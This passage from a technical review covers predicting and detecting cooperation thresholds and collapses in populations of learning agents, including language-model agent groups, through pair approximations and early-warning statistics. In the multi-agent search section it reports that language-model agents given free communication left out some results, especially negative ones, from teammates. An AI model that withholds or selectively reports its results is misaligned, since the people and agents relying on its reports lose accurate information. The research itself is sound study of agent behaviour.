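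*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, by Geng, Barfuss and Chen, calculates a threshold in advance with a pair approximation for Q-learners on a network. Each pair of neighbours plays a prisoner's dilemma in its own environment, which is either prosperous or degraded. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises its partner's by 5 in a prosperous environment or 1.2 in a degraded one. If both cooperate, the environment has an 80 percent chance of being prosperous in the next step. If either defects, the chance is 30 percent.

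An exact calculation would follow every agent's Q-values and every pair's environment. Geng and colleagues track only how often each combination of an agent's Q-values, a neighbour's Q-values and their shared environment occurs. The neighbour also learns from its other neighbours, so the calculation must include them too. To approximate their effect, Geng and colleagues assume that these agents depend only on the neighbour, not on the first agent.

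A second simplification is possible because environments change much faster than agents learn. With a learning rate of 0.001, Q-values barely change in one step, while the share of prosperous environments settles almost immediately. If agents cooperate half the time, both cooperate in a quarter of pairs, and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 30 = 42.5 percent of environments are prosperous. If everyone cooperates, the share is 80 percent. The equations can use these settled shares and describe only how Q-values change.

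The predicted learning curves closely matched the average of ten simulations with 100 agents, and the separation of speeds held for learning rates below about 0.001. Cooperation emerged when the benefits were 5 and 1.2, but not when both were 1.2. Geng and colleagues don't calculate the benefit at which cooperation starts to emerge, although their equations could be solved for it.

Such a threshold could be wrong even if the learning curves match well. If everyone cooperates, the correct Q-values in a prosperous environment are about 19.5 for cooperating and 18.4 for defecting. Agents with these values would still defect about a quarter of the time at the temperature used, yet the simulated agents approached full cooperation. Their estimates for defecting were probably outdated because they rarely tried it, as in the runs that Goll and colleagues studied. The equations include this effect,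 so they can match a temporary phase without showing what happens after it.

Pair approximations are also less accurate for some other populations, such as Szabó and Hauert's imitators. Slow learners average over many encounters, so chance clusters of cooperators probably matter less to them than to imitators.

### A formula from two competing habits

Analyzing what agents learn in more detail can sometimes produce a simple formula for the threshold. In the public goods game that Li and colleagues studied, Q-learners began to cooperate when r̂, the return to each member from a contribution of 1, reached about 0.533. In simulations just below and just above this value, the outcome depended on what an agent did after a round in which exactly one other member contributed.

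The agent can keep defecting, in which case contributions stop and it earns nothing. Or it can contribute in the next round while the other member stops, after which the two take turns. A lone contributor earns r̂ − 1, and in the following round it earns r̂ from the other member's contribution. With a discount factor of γ, taking turns is better than defecting when

(r̂ − 1) + γr̂ > 0, or r̂ > 1 / (1 + γ)

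For γ = 0.9, this gives a threshold of 0.526. Exploration occasionally interrupts the turns, which makes them less valuable. With an exploration rate of ε and groups of five, the threshold becomes

r̂ = (1 − ε/2) / [(1 − ε/2) + γ(1 − ε/2)⁵]

At ε = 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 0.531, about 0.4 percent below the simulated value. Li and colleagues also found good agreement for other discount factors and exploration rates. According to the formula, less patient agents need a higher return to start cooperating, with a threshold of 0.67 at γ = 0.5.

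Li and colleagues conclude from their analysis that this transition is continuous, although they call it abrupt. Just above the threshold, most groups still have no contributors, so cooperation starts at a low level. The formula alone couldn't establish that the transition is continuous, because two habits can also become equally rewarding at a threshold where cooperation jumps.

Simulations first had to identify the two competing habits before the formula could be derived. Those runs discarded the first ten billion steps before measuring anything. Once the habits were known, the formula could predict thresholds at new settings without more runs. There is no such formula for the second transition, at r̂ ≈ 0.803, where the chessboard pattern breaks down.

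### Learning the response rule from observed groups

Agents that exchange messages respond to more than the number of agents holding each opinion. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed either political statements or mathematics problems with two possible answers. Each agent had its own persona, along with friendly and unfriendly connections to other agents. In each of eight rounds, it read messages from these connections and then revised its opinion.

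El and colleagues model the probability that an agent will hold a given opinion in the next round. The model combines the agent's own leaning, the opinions of its friendly connections and those of its unfriendly ones in the same S-shaped curve as before. They estimated the weight of each input from observed changes of opinion, then tested the model on new questions and networks. The method therefore uses data from earlier groups to predict new ones, rather than tests of a single agent.

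On the scale used to score the model, predicting no change from one round to the next earns 50 percent. Across four language models, the model's predictions of the next round scored 75 to 86 percent. Its predictions of all eight rounds from the initial opinions scored 61 to 77 percent, compared with 53 to 65 percent for assuming that nobody changed. For a group of 64 agents, half built on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80 to 82 percent for the next round and 67 to 70 percent for all eight.

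Predictions of how often each outcome occurs were more accurate. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. The predicted share of each type was off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest error was about 10 points. It is harder to predict a particular group's type, because repeated runs with the same personas, network and question often ended differently.

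The fitted model also has a threshold, which is a critical temperature. El and colleagues added a temperature that makes opinions more random as it rises, and simulated the model at 41 temperatures. The observed groups correspond to a temperature below the critical one, which is consistent with their tendency to move from weak opinions towards consensus or polarization. To check where this threshold lies, an experimenter would have to weaken real agents' influence on one another until they no longer formed strong opinions.

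### How much communication a search needs

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of predicted and measured thresholds, using a cooperative task. In the task, 40 agents search for a hidden answer made of several parts. Each agent keeps a list of partial answers that might be correct. Every round, it tests one, shares the result with d other agents, and extends each surviving partial answer in two ways.

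Wrong answers multiply through these extensions, while shared results eliminate them. If a shared result eliminates a given wrong answer with probability q, the number of wrong answers is multiplied each round by approximately

2 × (1 − q)^d

For q = 0.1, this is 1.06 when d = 6 and 0.96 when d = 7, so the threshold lies between six and seven connections. In the full calculation, q rises as the search proceeds, because longer partial answers contain more parts that a test can rule out. Once all wrong answers are gone, none can reappear. But in a search with few rounds, the theory predicts a smooth rise in the success rate rather than a jump.

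Zheng and colleagues tested three tasks: a synthetic puzzle, finding a hidden configuration of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, and a physics task of finding which forces produce an observed motion. For rule-based agents, the measured thresholds were close to the predicted ones, although they averaged 17 percent higher in the physics task. The next table gives the results for four language models under two conditions. The experimenters either shared every test result automatically or told the agents to help the team but let them choose whom to contact and what to report.

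| Task | Predicted threshold | Measured, automatic sharing | Measured, free communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic puzzle | 6.10 | 6.39 to 6.88 | 7.06 to 16.01 |
| Collision-avoidance program | 10.90 | 10.05 to 12.90 | 12.88 to 29.15 |
| Physics | 6.10 | 8.17 to 10.95 | 8.48 to 17.07 |

With automatic sharing, the measured thresholds on the first two tasks were within 18 percent of the predictions. The physics thresholds were 34 to 80 percent higher than predicted. With free communication, the largest error on each task exceeded 160 percent. The measured values are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that, because Zheng and colleagues tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 connections and interpolated between them.

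Many agents left out some of their results, especially the negative ones that would have helped others eliminate wrong answers. The less a model reported, the more its threshold rose under free communication. Agents also repeated each other's tests, whereas the theory assumes that they choose their tests independently.

More reasoning increased this overlap. When Zheng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Luna, the average number of different parts that agents tested in the collision-avoidance task fell from 25.5 to 11.3. The communication threshold almost always rose, even though individual agents were at least as likely to finish the search. Someone who assumed that better agents need less communication would have wrongly predicted that the threshold would fall.

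### From agreement to social dilemmas

The calculations for language-model agents cover agreement, discussion and search, where agents don't gain by exploiting one another. Geng et al. and Li et al. studied social dilemmas, but they chose the rule their Q-learners use to respond to rewards. A forecaster has to measure how a language model responds to them.

In a large group playing a repeated dilemma, a researcher could present an agent with many invented histories and record how often it cooperates after each. If the agent reacts only to the share x that cooperated in the previous round, its responses form a curve f(x). The population can rest wherever f(x) = x. A resting point is unstable if the curve's slope there is greater than 1, because a small rise in cooperation then produces a larger one. A fold occurs where the curve just touches the line y = x, with a slope of exactly 1. Repeating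 the measurements at different levels of temptation to defect would show the level at which a fold appears.

Calculating the response from payoffs could give a threshold that doesn't exist in practice, as it did for most models in Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game.

A measured response can also change with the prompt. Itkin fitted simple response rules to a DeepSeek model's decisions about work and spending, then used them in a simulated economy. The correlation between unemployment and wage inflation in that economy was −0.73 when the model reasoned before answering and −0.43 when it didn't. Without reasoning, describing the same inflation figure more dramatically changed the correlation to +0.04. Flint and colleagues also warn that the choice probabilities they measured are specific to their task.

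A change in the other agents can have a similar effect, as it did with the generous Grok agents in Huynh and colleagues' game. A response measured among copies of one model may therefore be wrong for a mixed group. If agents negotiate, the share that cooperated last round is no longer enough to predict their choices. The forecaster would then need to fit a predictive model to observed groups, as El and colleagues did, and check it again whenever the mix of agents changes.

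Even an inaccurate calculation can help to plan a parameter sweep. In the search experiments' comparison of four models, every measured threshold was between 0.9 and 2.8 times the predicted value. For a prediction of 6.10 connections, a sweep based on that range would cover roughly 5 to 17 connections instead of 0 to 39.

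## Does a population give warning signs as it nears a threshold?

In simple models, a population recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a fold, so its cooperation level fluctuates more widely and each fluctuation lasts longer. Researchers have found these signs in simulated populations of imitators, though mostly close to the collapse. Nobody appears to have published a test designed to look for them in trained reinforcement learners, and the results of one test on language-model agents are hard to interpret.

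To look for these signs, a forecaster needs only a record of the population's behaviour, or permission to disturb the population and time its recovery. The forecaster doesn't first have to measure how each agent responds to its surroundings.

### Why recovery slows near a fold

Suppose the cooperation level x has a stable state, and a disturbance pushes it a small distance y away. Close to the stable state, the speed of return is proportional to the distance:

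dy/dt = −|λ|y, so y(t) = y(0) × exp(−|λ|t)

Here λ is the slope of dx/dt as a function of x at the resting point. The slope is negative at a stable state and positive at an unstable one, so it is zero at a fold, where the two states meet. Recovery therefore becomes very slow near a fold, which researchers call critical slowing down.

In the simplest equation with a fold, dx/dt = r + x², the recovery rate |λ| at the stable state is 2√(−r). As r rises from −0.04 to −0.01, the system covers three quarters of the distance to the fold, and the recovery rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. It falls by the same amount again over the last quarter, so the slowing is concentrated near the fold. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) gives the same square-root rule for typical folds in networks of many interacting elements.

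A population also receives small shocks all the time, for instance from its agents' random choices. Suppose these shocks are independent and add q to the variance of y per unit of time. Recovery removes variance at the rate 2|λ|V, where V is the current variance. The two balance when

V = q / (2|λ|)

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the deviation at one moment and the deviation one time unit later. After one unit, a fraction exp(−|λ|) of the original deviation remains, and the new shocks are unrelated to it, so

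autocorrelation = exp(−|λ|)

As |λ| approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. These formulas hold only while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the unstable state.

### The stag hunt before cooperation collapses

The earlier stag hunt with an exploration rate of δ = 0.3 and a bonus s for cooperating shows how large these changes are. Suppose each agent reconsiders its action about once per time unit and makes a softmax choice. The cooperation level then changes at the rate

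dx/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3x − 2 + s)/δ)) − x

This rule has the same resting points as smooth Q-learning, so cooperation again collapses at a fold when s falls to about −0.043. The recovery rate in the cooperative state is

|λ| = 1 − 3x(1 − x)/δ = 1 − 10x(1 − x)

| Bonus s | Cooperation level | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance relative to s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
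| −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| −0.03 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| −0.04 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 3.5 |
| −0.042 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 6.3 |

As the bonus falls from 0 to −0.04, average cooperation drops by less than 4 percentage points, but the variance in cooperation grows by a factor of 3.5 if shocks stay the same size. If the shocks come only from the agents' own random choices, they get larger as cooperation falls, and the variance grows by a factor of 5.3. In a population of 10,000, this would raise the standard deviation of the cooperation level from about 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

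An early warning is much harder to get. At s = −0.02, almost halfway to the fold, autocorrelation has risen by only 0.07. With 100 observations at each bonus, one per time unit, the standard error of that rise would be about 0.10. Roughly 850 observations at each bonus would be needed for the rise to be twice its standard error.

Autocorrelation also depends on how the agents learn. A population using smooth Q-learning with β = 1 recovers at 0.3 times the rates in the table, so its autocorrelation would rise from 0.88 to 0.97 as s falls from 0 to −0.04. A value of 0.88 would be normal for that population but a sign of danger for the one in the table, so a forecaster has to compare a population with its own past.

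### From a record to an indicator

An early-warning indicator is a statistic, such as variance or autocorrelation, that should change before a shift. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes a procedure for computing such an indicator and applies it to a simulated resource. Harvesting pressure rose steadily over 1,000 time steps and passed the fold at about step 956. The resource collapsed at about step 970, and the analysis used the record up to the collapse.

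They first removed the slow trend by subtracting a smoothed version of the record. Otherwise, the trend would look like slow recovery. By the usual formula, a record that falls in a straight line for 100 steps has an autocorrelation of 0.97, even if it doesn't fluctuate at all. But if the smoothed version follows the record too closely, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that serve as the warning.

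Next they calculated the autocorrelation and standard deviation within a window of 485 steps, half the length of the resource record. They repeated the calculation as they moved the window forward to the end of the record, which produced a series of values for each indicator.

Finally, they used Kendall's τ to test whether the indicator rose. τ is the share of pairs of indicator values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower, so an indicator that rises throughout has a τ of 1. Autocorrelation had a τ of 0.94.

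A high τ can also occur by chance. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so an indicator tends to drift smoothly up or down for long periods. Dakos and colleagues therefore fitted a simple random process to the detrended record and generated 1,000 artificial records from it. They checked how often these records, which had no threshold ahead, produced an equally strong trend.

Kendall's τ also does not measure the size of each rise. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that it may miss an acceleration. In the stag hunt, the recovery rate falls by 0.10 over the first 0.02 change in the bonus and by 0.20 over the next 0.02. That acceleration is a better clue to the distance from the fold than the direction of the trend is.

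The time between observations has to suit how quickly the population recovers from a disturbance. If the stag hunt were observed once every 10 time units, autocorrelation would rise from 0.02 to 0.31 as the bonus fell from 0 to −0.04. With ten observations per time unit, it would rise from 0.96 to 0.99. If observations are too far apart, the population recovers between them, and if they are very frequent, the same change in recovery produces only a small rise in autocorrelation near 1.

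### Disturbing a population or comparing its members

An experimenter who controls some of the agents can measure recovery directly by making a few of them defect and timing the population's return to its previous state. In the stag hunt, half of a small disturbance disappears within 1.7 time units at s = 0 and within 5.9 at s = −0.04. Measuring recovery this way takes much less time than estimating a variance.

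However, the test can cause the collapse it is supposed to warn of. The unstable state is about 12 percentage points below the cooperative one at s = 0, but only 3 points below at s = −0.04. Switching 5 percent of the population to defection would therefore be harmless at s = 0 but end cooperation at s = −0.04.

Another option is a spatial indicator, which compares many agents at a single moment. Masuda splits the variance across a network into two parts. One comes from lasting differences between agents, since an agent with many neighbours may normally behave differently from one with few. The other comes from fluctuations around those normal levels, and only this part can grow without limit near a fold.

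Even that growth appears only if the slow fluctuation affects some agents more than others. In the stag hunt above, all agents respond to the same population average, so their levels of cooperation rise and fall together. Comparing agents with each other would not reveal this fluctuation, but tracking the average over time would.

Masuda simulated one model on five networks of 29 to 4,941 elements. On the same network, the same indicator could rise as one control parameter approached its threshold and fall as another parameter approached its own. Subtracting each element's normal level, measured far from the threshold, makes the variance more reliable. It does little for measures of skewness or of similarity between neighbours, which don't consistently rise or fall near a threshold.

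According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), autocorrelation in a record over time can give a warning only if the measured quantity strongly reflects the slow fluctuation. The overall cooperation level is easy to record, but it may not reflect that fluctuation strongly enough.

### One cheater in a network of cooperators

*Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reports recovery tests on a population of imitators. At each step, a newcomer replaces a random agent. The newcomer picks a role model, preferring agents with high payoffs, then copies its strategy and links to each of its neighbours with probability q, the control parameter. A high q creates a dense network in which cooperators help many others, but a cheater can also exploit many cooperators.

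The experimenters ran 20,000 tests at each value of q. In each test, they added one cheater to a network of cooperators and waited until one of the two types had disappeared. Cooperation almost always survived over a wide range of q, but beyond that range its chance of survival dropped rapidly. When they instead added a single cooperator to a network of cheaters, it was never certain to take over, however low q was.

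The time needed to eliminate a cheater rose before the chance of survival fell below 50 percent, which is consistent with critical slowing down. The peak number of cheaters and the average number of links per agent also changed. For most of these measures, the strongest changes came close to the collapse.

The indicators were more accurate when selection was strong, which also made the collapse less abrupt. When two potential role models are ten points apart, a newcomer is 2.6 times as likely to pick the higher scorer under the stronger setting, but only 5 percent more likely under the weaker one. With weak selection, all the indicators were poor at identifying the rising risk until the data covered more than about 80 percent of the range leading up to the collapse.

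These results support the use of recovery tests, but the trends come from medians over 20,000 tests at each fixed q. Someone responsible for a single population would have only a few recoveries to compare, and the lengths of those recoveries vary by chance. Passive observation would be even less informative here, because the variance in a network's cooperation level stays at zero until a cheater arrives.

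### Outbreaks of defection

A population can also leave a cooperative state without a fold nearby. *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks* (Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross, 2014) studies this in a network where agents copy successful strategies and rewire their links. The agents play the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as chicken. The control parameter is how often agents rewire links relative to how often they change strategy.

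As the researchers slowly raised the rewiring rate, a steady mix of strategies gave way to small oscillations. The variance in the number of links between cooperators and defectors rose before the oscillations began, and extrapolating that rise predicted their start well. The variance in the share of cooperators showed no clear pattern, so an observer who recorded only the cooperation level would have missed the warning.

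At still higher rewiring rates, the population approached full cooperation and stayed there for a while, then had a sudden outbreak of defection and slowly recovered. Full cooperation is a saddle in this model, meaning the population returns to it after some disturbances but moves away after others. The few defectors needed to start an outbreak may be absent or too rare to notice for a long time. The population behaved like the paths in the ecological public good that paused near an unstable state and then separated.

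Kuehn and colleagues propose a warning sign for this kind of shift, based on the logarithm of the population's distance from full cooperation. The logarithm falls in a straight line while the population approaches the saddle, because the distance shrinks exponentially, and it starts to rise once an outbreak begins. In a simple two-variable example where the true growth rate was 0.5, estimates from two measurements were 0.51 and 0.57.

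This sign appears only after the departure has started, but it can still leave some time to act. If the share of defectors grew at a rate of 0.5, it would take about 9 time units to rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, and at the same rate another 8 to reach 50 percent. In the cooperation model, the sign was visible before drops at rewiring rates of about 0.944 and 0.957. The researchers didn't set a cut-off for raising an alarm in that model, so the sign's rate of false alarms there is unknown.

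### Forecasting who will win

In *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find warning patterns instead of choosing an indicator in advance. They ran 20,000 simulations of 100 imitators playing a prisoner's dilemma, with 10 percent defecting at the start. The neural networks received the numbers of cooperators, defectors and each type of link over the first 30 to 1,000 steps and predicted which strategy would take over.

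With weak selection, the neural networks' overall accuracy was high however few steps they saw, but they were poor at identifying collapses, especially from short records. The researchers attribute this to the small number of collapses in the training data. Overall accuracy can be high even if every collapse is missed. For example, if payoffs had no effect on copying, defectors would take over in 10 percent of runs, so always predicting recovery would be right 90 percent of the time.

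With strong selection, collapses were more common, so the two outcomes were closer to equally common, and the networks predicted collapses better. But overall accuracy was only about 60 percent from records of 100 steps or fewer, and high accuracy required 500 or 1,000 steps. Only one agent updates per step, so in 1,000 steps each agent has updated ten times on average, and one strategy may already be well ahead.

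Predictions were also more accurate when the temptation to defect was higher, and on networks where a few agents have many links. But conditions stayed constant during each run, so the neural networks were forecasting the result of a contest that had already begun. This is easier than recognising that an undisturbed population is drifting towards a threshold.

### Signs inside learning agents

The agents in these tests copied one another. The closest result for agents that learn from reward comes from a study with a different purpose, *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies drives the emergence of group cooperation* (Di, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It simulated 60 agents that each keep one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. If at least 70 percent cooperate, cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1. Otherwise, everyone loses 1. Agents choose at random on 3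 percent of steps and take the action with the higher estimate on the rest.

In the run the researchers describe in detail, high cooperation began by chance at step 689 and collapsed at step 1,081. The share of cooperators gave no warning of the collapse, but the agents' estimates did. At step 820, when cooperation recovered from a brief disruption, the gap between an agent's two estimates was at least 0.5 and mostly between 1 and 2. By step 1,080 the average gap was 0.70, and the nine agents with gaps below 0.3 were the first to switch.

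The gap shrinks because exploration corrects outdated estimates, as it did for Goll and colleagues' Q-learners. Here the learning rate is 0.2, so an agent that expects −1 from defecting needs eleven random defections, each earning 1, to raise that estimate above the 0.8 it gets from cooperating.

Whether this process shows in agents' behaviour depends on how they choose their actions. An agent that takes the action it rates higher, except on its random steps, cooperates equally often with a gap of 2 or 0.3. A softmax learner with a temperature of 1 would show the change gradually, cooperating 88 percent of the time with a gap of 2, 73 percent with a gap of 1 and 57 percent with a gap of 0.3.

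This is evidence that an agent's estimates can be more informative than its actions, but Di and colleagues compared two moments they chose in hindsight. They didn't measure how often gaps shrink without a collapse. Conditions also stayed constant, so the run doesn't show whether recovery slows as a control parameter approaches a fold.

A proper test on Q-learners would also have to account for slow learning, which can keep autocorrelation high even far from a threshold. Suppose an agent keeps taking the same action in the same situation and its rewards vary independently. With the lattice studies' learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.9, each update keeps 99 percent of the previous deviation in the agent's estimate, so the estimate's autocorrelation from one update to the next is normally 0.99. Observing the estimate every 100 updates would lower that normal value to 0.37 and leave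 more room for a visible rise.

### Slow recovery in a language-model community

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in communities of agents built on GPT-4o. The agents work in shared factories and can give away resources, attack one another or use resources to create new agents. Agents die when they run out of resources. The researchers changed the prompts to make agents reject a particular value, such as benevolence or respect for tradition.

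For this test, half the agents received the changed prompt, and communities began with 3 to 33 agents. In the runs that didn't collapse, the researchers measured how strongly each day's deviation from the average population size predicted the next day's (the autocorrelation). They also estimated the gap between the stable population size and the unstable one below it. The recovery time in the table, calculated from the autocorrelation, is the number of steps a disturbance would take to shrink to 37 percent of its original size.

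| Value rejected | Autocorrelation | Implied recovery time | Gap between stable and unstable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 66 steps | 19.0 agents |
| Tradition | 0.958 | 23 steps | 21.4 agents |
| Power | 0.989 | 90 steps | 11.2 agents |
| Benevolence | 0.993 | 142 steps | 5.4 agents |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that communities without benevolence or power are closer to a tipping point and those without tradition are further from one. Even differences in autocorrelation as small as those between these communities can matter when the values are near 1. A fall from 0.985 to 0.958 would mean the population recovers almost three times as fast.

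However, the runs lasted only 50 or 100 steps, too short to measure a recovery time of 90 or 142. Many communities also started far from their stable size, and the researchers report no detrending. Growth or decline alone can give a population a high autocorrelation. Communities without tradition grew quickly at first, so they may have finished growing sooner.

The autocorrelation over longer intervals also doesn't fit the simple theory. If disturbances decayed exponentially, an autocorrelation of 0.958 after one step would fall to about 0.7 after eight steps and 0.65 after ten. In the communities without tradition, it was negative by then. The four autocorrelations are in the same order as the gaps, but both measures come from the same runs, so the same drift could have affected both.

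These autocorrelations are therefore weak evidence of nearness to a threshold. They also measure population size rather than cooperation, and they come from four separate conditions rather than from one condition as it changes. A better test would start each community near its stable size, change the share of agents with the altered prompt in small steps, and observe the community for several hundred steps at each share. At the study's average of 5,560 tokens per agent per step, 500 steps with 16 agents would use about 44 million tokens.

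## When do warning signs fail or mislead?

Early-warning indicators detect slower recovery from small disturbances. They miss a shift if the population changes state before recovery slows, or if the slowing doesn't show in the quantity the forecaster records. They raise false alarms when recovery slows but no shift follows. Better statistics help with some of these problems, but nobody appears to have measured how often the indicators raise false alarms in populations of learning agents.

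### Shifts without a slow approach

The theory behind the indicators assumes that conditions drift slowly towards a threshold. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) list noise, rapid change and sudden shocks as causes of abrupt shifts for which the theory predicts no warning.

Noise can tip a population before a forecaster has enough data to detect the warning signs, a problem that *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) calls a "race against the clock." In the stag hunt with an exploration rate of 0.3, the fold is at a bonus of about −0.043, but cooperation can collapse before the bonus falls that far. If enough agents happen to defect at once, cooperation falls below the unstable state and keeps falling. For 1,000 agents that each reconsider once per time unit,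 the average wait for this is roughly 2.5 million time units at a bonus of 0, 2,500 at −0.02, and 200 at −0.03. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation at −0.03 takes about 220 observations, so the population would often tip first.

The wait before noise causes a shift grows exponentially with population size. With 10,000 agents, it is billions of time units at a bonus of −0.03, so noise matters only very close to the fold. With 100 agents, it is on the order of 100 time units even at a bonus of 0, which makes early warning nearly useless for small groups in this game.

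On a lattice, the outcome also depends on how the cooperators happen to be arranged. In the punishment study by Zhao and colleagues, runs with the same parameters ended differently because the surviving clusters of cooperators grew in some and died out in others, which they liken to droplets forming in a gas. An indicator of distance from a fold can't be used to distinguish these runs, because they are all equally far from it.

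Rapid change can cause a shift even if a good outcome remains available throughout. Wang and colleagues also varied how fast the resource responds in the reinforcing version of their model, where abundance favours cooperation. All the populations started with little cooperation. At the three fastest speeds, the resource ran down before the agents learned to cooperate. At the slowest, which was half the speed of the next, they had time to learn. The agents' own behaviour drove the resource, so this doesn't test what happens when outside conditions change too fast. In both cases, though, the decisive change happens within a few rounds of learning, which is too few for a forecaster to estimate a variance.

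A model update or the arrival of new agents can move a population past a threshold in one step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and recommends re-testing every updated agent. Records from before such a change are a poor guide because the population never passed through the conditions in between. For example, replacing a single Gemini agent with Qwen made most of Huynh and colleagues' groups miss their target. The language-model wars that began in the first period had no earlier record to examine.

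### Watching the wrong variable

Even when a population does approach a fold slowly, the forecaster may be recording something that mostly reflects other influences. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed a system with one variable that slows down near the fold and others that don't. The forecaster sees a mixture of them. If d is the distance to the fold, the variance of the mixture is

V = A/√d + B

where A/√d comes from the slow variable and B from the others. Near the fold the first part always dominates, but far from it a large B can hide the increase.

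Suppose a company raises an alarm when the variance of its agents' total earnings has grown by 50 percent. If earnings depend only on cooperation, the alarm goes off after 56 percent of the distance to the fold. If fast changes in customer demand initially contribute as much variance as cooperation does, it goes off after 75 percent. If they contribute ten times as much, it goes off after 98 percent. Someone who ignored these changes in demand and used the variance to estimate the remaining distance would also overestimate it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

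Recording changes in cooperation instead of its level can also hide the warning. In the stag hunt, the variance of the cooperation level more than triples as the bonus falls from 0 to −0.04. With shocks of the same size, the variance of the change from one time unit to the next grows by only 15 percent, because slow recovery makes deviations last longer without making each step much larger.

In other populations, the important variable is something other than behaviour. In the reputation study by Zhao and colleagues, reputations built up during the long spell of defection before cooperation recovered. A record of average reputation should therefore have given warning of the recovery, although a record of cooperation did not. In the simulations by Di and colleagues, the shift went the other way, and cooperation looked stable while the gaps between the agents' estimates shrank.

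Lasting differences between agents cause a similar problem for indicators that compare many agents at one moment. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) subtracts each element's average, measured far from the threshold, before calculating the variance across the network. Its simulations cover species interactions, epidemics, gene regulation and a general model of elements with two stable states, on 40 networks and under ten combinations of model and changing condition.

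When the connections between elements weakened, the ordinary variance usually fell as the threshold approached. The adjusted variance rose at an increasing rate in at least 85 percent of networks for eight of the ten combinations, and in 60 percent for the worst combination. Observing a random 20 percent of the elements worked almost as well as observing all of them.

This method could suit large networks of agents, since the operator needs only one snapshot at each stage and doesn't need to know which agents interact. But the operator must have recorded a baseline while the population was safe, and would need a new one after each model update. Like other spatial indicators, the method also misses fluctuations that all agents share.

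### Slowing down without a jump

Recovery can also slow before a change that involves no jump. If the exploration rate in the stag hunt is 0.8 instead of 0.3, the system has only one stable state at every bonus. As the bonus falls from 1 to 0, cooperation declines smoothly from 89 to 11 percent, and raising the bonus again restores it. Yet autocorrelation rises from 0.53 to 0.94 halfway through the decline, the same value it reaches just before cooperation collapses at an exploration rate of 0.3. An alarm based on autocorrelation would go off in both cases, although only the collapse is hard to reverse.

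*Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi et al., 2013) describes how warning signs in ecology can appear before a transition that is not abrupt. The same happens with agents that imitate each other on a lattice, which take longer and longer to settle as cooperation falls continuously to zero.

The newer method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) at least separates an ordinary rise in variance from the accelerating rise expected near a threshold. It measures the variance at successive values of a control parameter and, after each one, fits both a straight line and a curve that shoots up at some later value. If the curve fits much better three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and estimates the threshold as that later value.

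In simulations with up to 50 parameter values and 100 observations at each, the method detected 93 to 100 percent of approaching thresholds. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two models without a threshold. In one of those two models, random fluctuations grew at a steady rate, and Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a rising trend, averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the models with a threshold.

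However, the method raised an alarm in 96 percent of runs of a harvesting model in which the resource declines continuously to zero. It isn't designed to ignore such transitions. In principle, the shape of the curve could help identify the kind of threshold, because variance grows as 1/√d near a fold and as 1/d near several other kinds. But Masuda found the estimated shape too variable for this. The estimated locations of the thresholds were also unreliable. Depending on the model, 21 to 91 percent of them were off by no more than a tenth of the tested parameter range. A smooth but very steep change, like the one in the stag hunt at an exploration rate of 0.8, would be a harder test for false alarms than either of the two models.

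### Too little data and too few survivors

*Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) examines the trade-off between missed collapses and false alarms when data are limited. In the stag hunt, with 100 observations at a bonus of 0 and another 100 at −0.02, an alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the real rise in autocorrelation only about one time in six.

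Deliberately disturbing the population and timing a few recoveries can replace hundreds of passive observations, which gets around part of this limit. In a stag hunt with 10,000 agents, switching 2 percent of them to defection is large enough to detect above natural fluctuations of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, but too small to end cooperation at a bonus of −0.04. With 100 agents, natural fluctuations are ten times as large, so no disturbance is both detectable and safe. An operator of software agents might be able to disturb a copy of the population instead, if the agents' surroundings can be copied too. Disturbances still can't distinguish a fold from a smooth change with slow recovery.

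*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* addresses the problem of studying only populations that collapsed. A researcher may find rising variance in nearly all of them, but this is little help in estimating how likely a population with rising variance is to collapse, because variance may rise just as often in populations that survive. Choosing collapses after the fact also favours records in which fluctuations happened to grow by chance.

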